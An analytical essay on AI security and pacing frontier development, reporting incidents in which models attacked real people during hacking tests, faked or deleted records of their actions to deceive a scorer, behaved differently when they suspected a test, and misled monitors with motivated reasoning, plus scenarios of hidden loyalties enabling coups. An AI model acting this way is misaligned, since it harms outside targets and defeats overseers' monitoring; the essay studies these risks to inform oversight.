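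One possible explanation for AISI's incident is that Mythos 5 mistook the maintainer for a character in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) by replaying the scene in a simulation with no internet connection. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, although when they asked it separately, it said that attacking would harm a real person. When they also explicitly told it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

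They then built 100 other simulated hacking challenges and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise:

| Developer | Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
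| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |

These rates do not apply to ordinary use, because every run began with a summary of failed attempts at the challenge and the models had no cyber filters.

Anthropic's newer models behaved far better than Mythos 5, but they were much more likely to recognise the exercise as a test of their behaviour. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not rule out that the newer models behaved well because they noticed the test, in which case they might behave worse in real work. OpenAI's models behaved worse with each generation, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 32% for GPT-6 Astra. But Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it might act differently on a real network.

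Ability seems to explain part of the difference between models. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 held back, the reasons they wrote down were mostly practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. A more capable model would overcome more of those obstacles, so this danger grows as the leading models improve, unless training removes the tendency to attack.

It is hard to say which danger was larger in 2026. By early October, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3, while leading closed models had attacked real targets in tests at both OpenAI and AISI. But OpenAI and AISI published what went wrong, which criminals have no reason to do. The incidents still show that a frontier model is not safe just because a responsible organisation holds it.

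Anything a frontier model does first, a downloaded model can do later. OpenAI said in August that open-source models would soon reach comparable capabilities, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched Mythos 5 in some of AISI's hacking tests. If a downloaded model behaves as Mythos 5 did, no developer can see it or switch it off. Few people could afford to run 700 agents for days, but a well-funded gang might. The July incidents therefore gave organisations that defend against widely available AI an early warning, and the months since have been part of their adaptation buffer.

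### States with secret models

Defending against widely available AI does little to address Amodei's main worry, an authoritarian government with a secret model. Outsiders cannot test the model or learn when it gained a particular skill, and the government may be using it long before a similar model is available to download.

Suppose a closed developer reaches a dangerous capability in March and an open-weight model matches it in August. A bank worried about criminals has five months to prepare. If a hostile state reaches the same capability in April, a defence ministry has one month, and the ministry may not find out that the state has the capability until after an attack.

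A secret state model is probably not ahead of the frontier for now. China's best public models trail the American ones by months, and a secret project would need the same scarce chips. But a government could pool the chips of several companies or steal the weights of a leading model. A secret state model that is somewhat better than anything available for download is a more realistic worry than one that is better than every other model.

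A state also has good reason to save a secret model for valuable targets, such as ministries, power grids, weapons manufacturers and AI developers, because every use risks exposing it. These targets need defences that can cope with a frontier model. For a school or a small business, the best open-weight model is still a sensible benchmark. Governments can also threaten a hostile state with retaliation, which is the deterrent Hendrycks and colleagues rely on.

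### The power that a lead gives its holder

A model strong enough to protect a country from everyone else's AI could also help its owner take power. Today, even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that sufficiently advanced AI could remove that check by doing those people's jobs.

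They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could staff the army or government with AI systems loyal to the leader personally. Someone at an AI company could give a model a hidden loyalty that testers fail to find, and the model would carry that loyalty into every institution that adopts it. Or a small group could have sole access to abilities, such as planning or hacking, that far exceed anyone else's.

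The last of these follows from relying on a lead. A bigger gap between the guardian and widely available models protects the public better against criminals, but it also leaves them less able to resist if the guardian's owner turns against them. A hidden loyalty in the guardian would be just as damaging, because power companies and ministries would install the compromised model to make themselves safer.

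The usual remedy is to divide the power. Davidson and colleagues want developers to share powerful capabilities with several parties that can check each other, to set rules against using AI for a coup, and to test models for secret loyalties. Zuckerberg's proposal to give the government early versions of new models would be safer if, for example, experts working for the legislature and the courts also had access. Sharing models with a few vetted parties does not make more capable AI widely available unless the weights leak, but each additional holder makes a leak more likely.

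No one has carried out a coup of this kind, so the case rests on reasoning about future systems. The Hugging Face incident is a small example of dependence on the leading developers. One developer's agents attacked the company, and another developer's safeguards stopped it from using a leading model to investigate. Hugging Face had an alternative because a third developer had published its model's weights. Open-weight models help criminals, but they also limit the leading companies' power in this way, which is a reason not to make those companies' lead as large as possible.

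### Can developers oversee their own frontier systems?

A good reply to these worries is that people can watch frontier systems directly, because there are few of them and they run in large data centres that belong to known companies. Thousands of private copies of an open-weight model are much harder to watch. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model responsible, and restricted access to it. On this view, frontier systems need a separate defence of isolation, monitoring and outside inspection, while banks and hospitals can go on preparing for the models that anyone can download.

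Some of the 2026 evidence supports this. In its technical report, OpenAI concludes that the safeguards in its public products would have detected the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If so, the main mistake was testing a powerful model without them. OpenAI has since begun isolating its test environments more strictly and using more computing power to monitor the agents' written reasoning. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in such tests, and is introducing monitoring that can block an agent while it works. None of these measures requires a guardian more capable than the frontier model, because the developer controls the machines the model runs on.

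Yet OpenAI had that control from the start, and almost ten weeks still passed between the first unauthorised message and the alert that led the company to investigate.

Monitoring also depends on records that a capable agent may be able to change. METR found that agents trying to deceive the scorer had extensively researched how to fake or delete the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it small in scale.

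A truthful record can also mislead a monitor. Mythos 5 often wrote that its target was simulated and gave reasons that did not support the claim. For example, it took a file with instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. A monitor that accepts the explanation would classify the model's actions as an exercise. They note that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed one of Anthropic's own incidents for this reason.

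Outside inspectors can catch some of what a developer misses, but they work under tight limits. METR's team had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts to examine, so it had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published findings, though METR says nothing else important was removed without a note in the report. METR also admits that it considered whether its conduct might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR pilot on the risks from AI agents inside their companies, which led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but if inspection depends on invitations, the company with the most to hide can avoid it by not inviting anyone.

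METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report tests the reply more generally. Anthropic had judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models to be low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

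If METR is right, people are safe from the leading models mainly because those models' abilities are still limited, rather than because of direct oversight. Developers are working hard to remove that limit. Toner left AI takeover out of her argument because adapting over time may not work against machines more capable than people. The same doubt applies to oversight that improves only after each incident, which is one reason Amodei wants leading developers to pace their progress. A company that wants to show its next model is safe will need evidence that its controls would hold even if the model could cause a catastrophe and tried to.

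## Can leading developers slow down and still keep their lead?

Leading developers can probably slow down for a few weeks and stay ahead of open-weight models, but not for a year. If guardians only have to outmatch what anyone can download, a developer with a lead of several months could use some of that time to make its next model safer. Amodei wants more time than that. He thinks "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger, but also that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

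### What a pause does to the lead

Suppose that the leading developers all stop improving their models for P months, and that open-weight developers normally match them L months later. Followers who make all their progress independently keep moving during the pause, so their lag shrinks to L − P. Followers who learn partly from the leaders' models lose some time too:

lead after the pause = L − (1 − s) × P

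Here s is the share of the followers' progress that depends on the leaders, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it).

Suppose the lag is four months, the low end of the measured range, and the leaders pause for six weeks. Without the pause, they would reach a dangerous capability on 1 March.

| | Leaders reach it | Anyone can download it | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 1 March | 1 July | 17 weeks |
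| Pause, independent followers (s = 0) | 12 April | 1 July | 11 weeks |
| Pause, half-dependent followers (s = 0.5) | 12 April | 22 July | 14 weeks |
| Pause, fully dependent followers (s = 1) | 12 April | 12 August | 17 weeks |

If followers are independent, the capability becomes public on the same day as before. But defenders get the frontier model six weeks later, so they have 11 weeks instead of 17 to use it before attackers catch up. A hospital training its staff loses nothing, because it does not need the model. A browser maker that needs the model, and takes six to eight weeks to find flaws, fix them and install the updates, would still finish in time. The slow organisation that needs 22 weeks would finish almost 11 weeks late instead of almost 5.

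A pause would not slow dependent followers immediately, because they are four months behind and still have four months of the leaders' earlier progress to copy. The gap in ability would narrow during the pause and widen again only when the followers ran out of progress to copy.

Pauses also add up. If leaders and independent followers otherwise move at the same speed, three six-week pauses would use up the whole four-month lead.

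If only one developer paused, guardians could switch to a rival's model and keep nearly the same lead over open-weight models. The developer that paused would fall behind its rivals, and only its own models would be safer.

### What developers have proposed and done

The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the industry might have to slow down to give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels". His reasoning is close to Toner's case for an adaptation buffer.

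Amodei set out a plan in September. He gave two reasons for it: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. As Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, uses the word, pacing does not mean halting research. It means that companies take long enough to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders confirm it. The plan has three steps:

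1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

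In a second essay, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, which was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities teams to safety projects.

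Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. A waiting period helps defenders because a bank, for example, can use the new model to look for flaws while its developer may not yet use it to build a successor. During a delay in training, defenders have no new model to use.

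OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. Each company would promise not to lower its models' loss below a certain level until it could understand and monitor them well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf and published the company's own loss curve, but pointed out that pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning. This is a large gap for limiting misuse, because Z.ai made GLM-5.3 much better at hacking through post-training alone.

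Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on pretraining loss. Among open-weight reasoning models with equally good pretraining, scores on Epoch AI's index rose about half as fast as the best open-weight scores overall. A limit on loss might at best halve the speed of progress. If leaders moved at half speed and independent followers did not slow down, a four-month lead would last eight months. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

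A third proposal limits how companies use their chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) give an example in which a company cuts capabilities research from 66% of its compute to 20% and uses 51% to serve customers. Guardians might benefit directly, because they could run more copies of a model if more compute went to customers. Dean and Larsen warn that companies could cheat a simple version of the accounting, but think stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%.

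### Why a six-week delay may postpone danger by only three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled Anthropic's measures. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median estimate that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The effect is so small because Anthropic has delayed one training run, while its staff can keep improving algorithms, data and existing models. The run that starts in January should therefore use better methods than a November run would have.

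A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to each new model. If developers kept to a 14-day wait while AI was taking over AI research, the group's model predicts that the wait would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. For a 60-to-90-day wait starting in January 2027, it predicts delays of about two months for the first and three and a half to five months for the second. These predicted delays are medians of very wide ranges.

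The two-to-three-day estimate is how much later dangerous capabilities arrive than they otherwise would have, while the lead arithmetic measures the gap between leaders and followers. The arithmetic also assumes that the leaders' progress stops completely for six weeks. Anthropic's did not, so a better value for P in this case is about three days. With independent followers, a four-month lead would then shrink from 122 days to 119.

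So Anthropic's delay uses up very little of the lead but also gives society very little extra time. Neither number measures how much safer the next model will be, and six weeks of work on security and alignment could be worth a lot even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent the time on post-training anyway. Another replied that moving researchers to safety work is itself a sacrifice. Embedded evaluators could settle such questions if they are allowed to publish what they find.

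### Rivals a few months behind

A leading developer's advantage over other frontier developers is much less secure than its advantage over open-weight models. Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the leader stopped work completely for six weeks while a rival two months behind kept going, its lead would shrink to less than three weeks.

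Which developer leads also changes over time. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's scores on Epoch AI's index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, which put the company ahead for a while. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, and it caught up. A company that stops at the wrong moment might not regain its position for a year.

Axios compares the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by continuing, whatever the others do, although all of them might prefer that everyone slowed down. Anthropic has made the same point about pausing alone, which it said "would change who the front-runner is" without creating a wider process of deliberation (quoted in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that, according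 to Anthropic, a lasting pause requires the leading developers to take part and to have a credible way to show that they have slowed down.

Some critics doubt that companies will meet those conditions voluntarily. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that the AI industry cannot restrain itself. Karpf notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can publish criticism of a developer but cannot fine it.

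Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that earlier, temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Support for such pacing is uneven. According to *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026), Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed Amodei's September essay and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed it more cautiously, but the White House pushed back. The second step of the plan is hard to carry out without the government.

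### Theft of weights and methods

Anyone who steals a leading model's weights catches up at once, however long the lead was, so developers have good reason to improve security before training a stronger model. They can roughly compare how much of their lead they would lose by delaying training with how much they would lose to theft.

Suppose that a thief would publish the weights, erasing the guardians' entire four-month lead. A complete six-week stop uses up 42 of those 122 days, so it protects the lead only if it cuts the chance of theft by more than 34 percentage points. A three-day delay needs to cut the chance by only 2.5 points. Working on security while research continues therefore seems worthwhile, at least for preserving the lead. This comparison leaves out a thief who keeps the model secret, as a hostile state probably would.

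Methods are harder to guard than weights because employees take them to new jobs. Anthropic evidently considers its methods valuable to rivals. It let METR study how much AI was speeding up its research, but then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Such secrecy helps preserve the lead, but makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a developer is slowing down.

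### Where does the lead come from?

A leader that pauses can regain the ground it loses only if it normally improves faster than its followers. It makes up for a six-week pause in six weeks if it improves twice as fast as they do, but needs 24 weeks if it is only 25% faster.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what a common data-centre chip manages, would do about 3 × 10²¹ in three months, so

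chips needed = 10²⁶ / (3.1 × 10²¹) ≈ 32,000

That is a lot of hardware, but many companies and governments could get it. If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed by a factor of six each year, the rate Ho and colleagues estimate, the same run would need about 5,400 chips after one year and 900 after two.

In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) sees this as bad news for plans to slow the spread of AI by monitoring large data centres, because a dangerous model might soon need only a small, unmonitored data centre. Another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Kaplan's statement covers most Claude models, not all. The strongest may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations, and those are the models that matter for a frontier target.

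A rival can close much of a lead in algorithms by learning a few secrets, and a lead in data may be even easier to copy. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, while better model designs and training methods cut it by a factor of only 3.7. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of Kaplan's figure, so the split may differ at the frontier.

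But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find out which ideas work. A developer with far more chips can run more experiments and might rebuild its lead after a pause.

METR attributes 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share at under half, using a model in which

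progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour includes work by people and by AI. If AI doubles labour and compute stays the same, research goes about 1.5 times as fast. If the company also doubles its research compute, research goes twice as fast. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute, so an estimate that leaves this out overstates AI's contribution. This matters for pacing because regulators can limit chips more easily than ideas.

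Using OpenAI's published figures, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated for METR that the company's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). Standard scaling laws would predict slower improvement instead. At the new rate, a six-week stop would give up as much improvement in loss as OpenAI used to make in ten months.

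If AI is now speeding up its own development, a leader with the best AI may pull away from its followers, and could then pause for longer without losing its lead. It would also have more need to pause, since Amodei thinks this process could escape human control. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) gives a less dramatic explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. A one-off gain of that kind would not rebuild a lead after a pause.

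The faster fall in loss may also exaggerate the change in what models can do. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two indexes of overall ability show no such break in trend. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Because the cause is so uncertain, a developer would be unwise to plan a long pause assuming it can catch up afterwards.

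### China, and steps that may be too small

The most common objection to slowing down is that it would help China. Critics of the July statement called it naive for this reason, and Amodei opposes a complete stop because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. According to the summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to hold China back, such as tighter chip controls, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

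AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker models to distil and less advanced algorithms and weights to steal. If so, s is well above zero, though how far above depends on how much distillation helps, which is disputed. If Lambert is right that the benefits of distillation are not crucial, most Chinese progress would continue during an American pause.

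Other critics think Anthropic has done too little. Mowshowitz calls its safety standards "woefully inadequate". Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and to use the time to negotiate an international agreement. He thinks American companies should resume only if the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race, and then as slowly as they can without losing.

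Amodei's figures support part of this criticism. Suppose American companies are twelve months ahead, the top of his range, and stop for a year. Chinese developers would catch up by the end of that year if their progress didn't depend on American models. If half of it did, the American lead would shrink to six months after a one-year pause and disappear after a two-year pause. The extra time Amodei hopes for therefore has to come from something other than the existing lead, such as an agreement that includes China or controls that slow Chinese developers about as much as American developers slow themselves.
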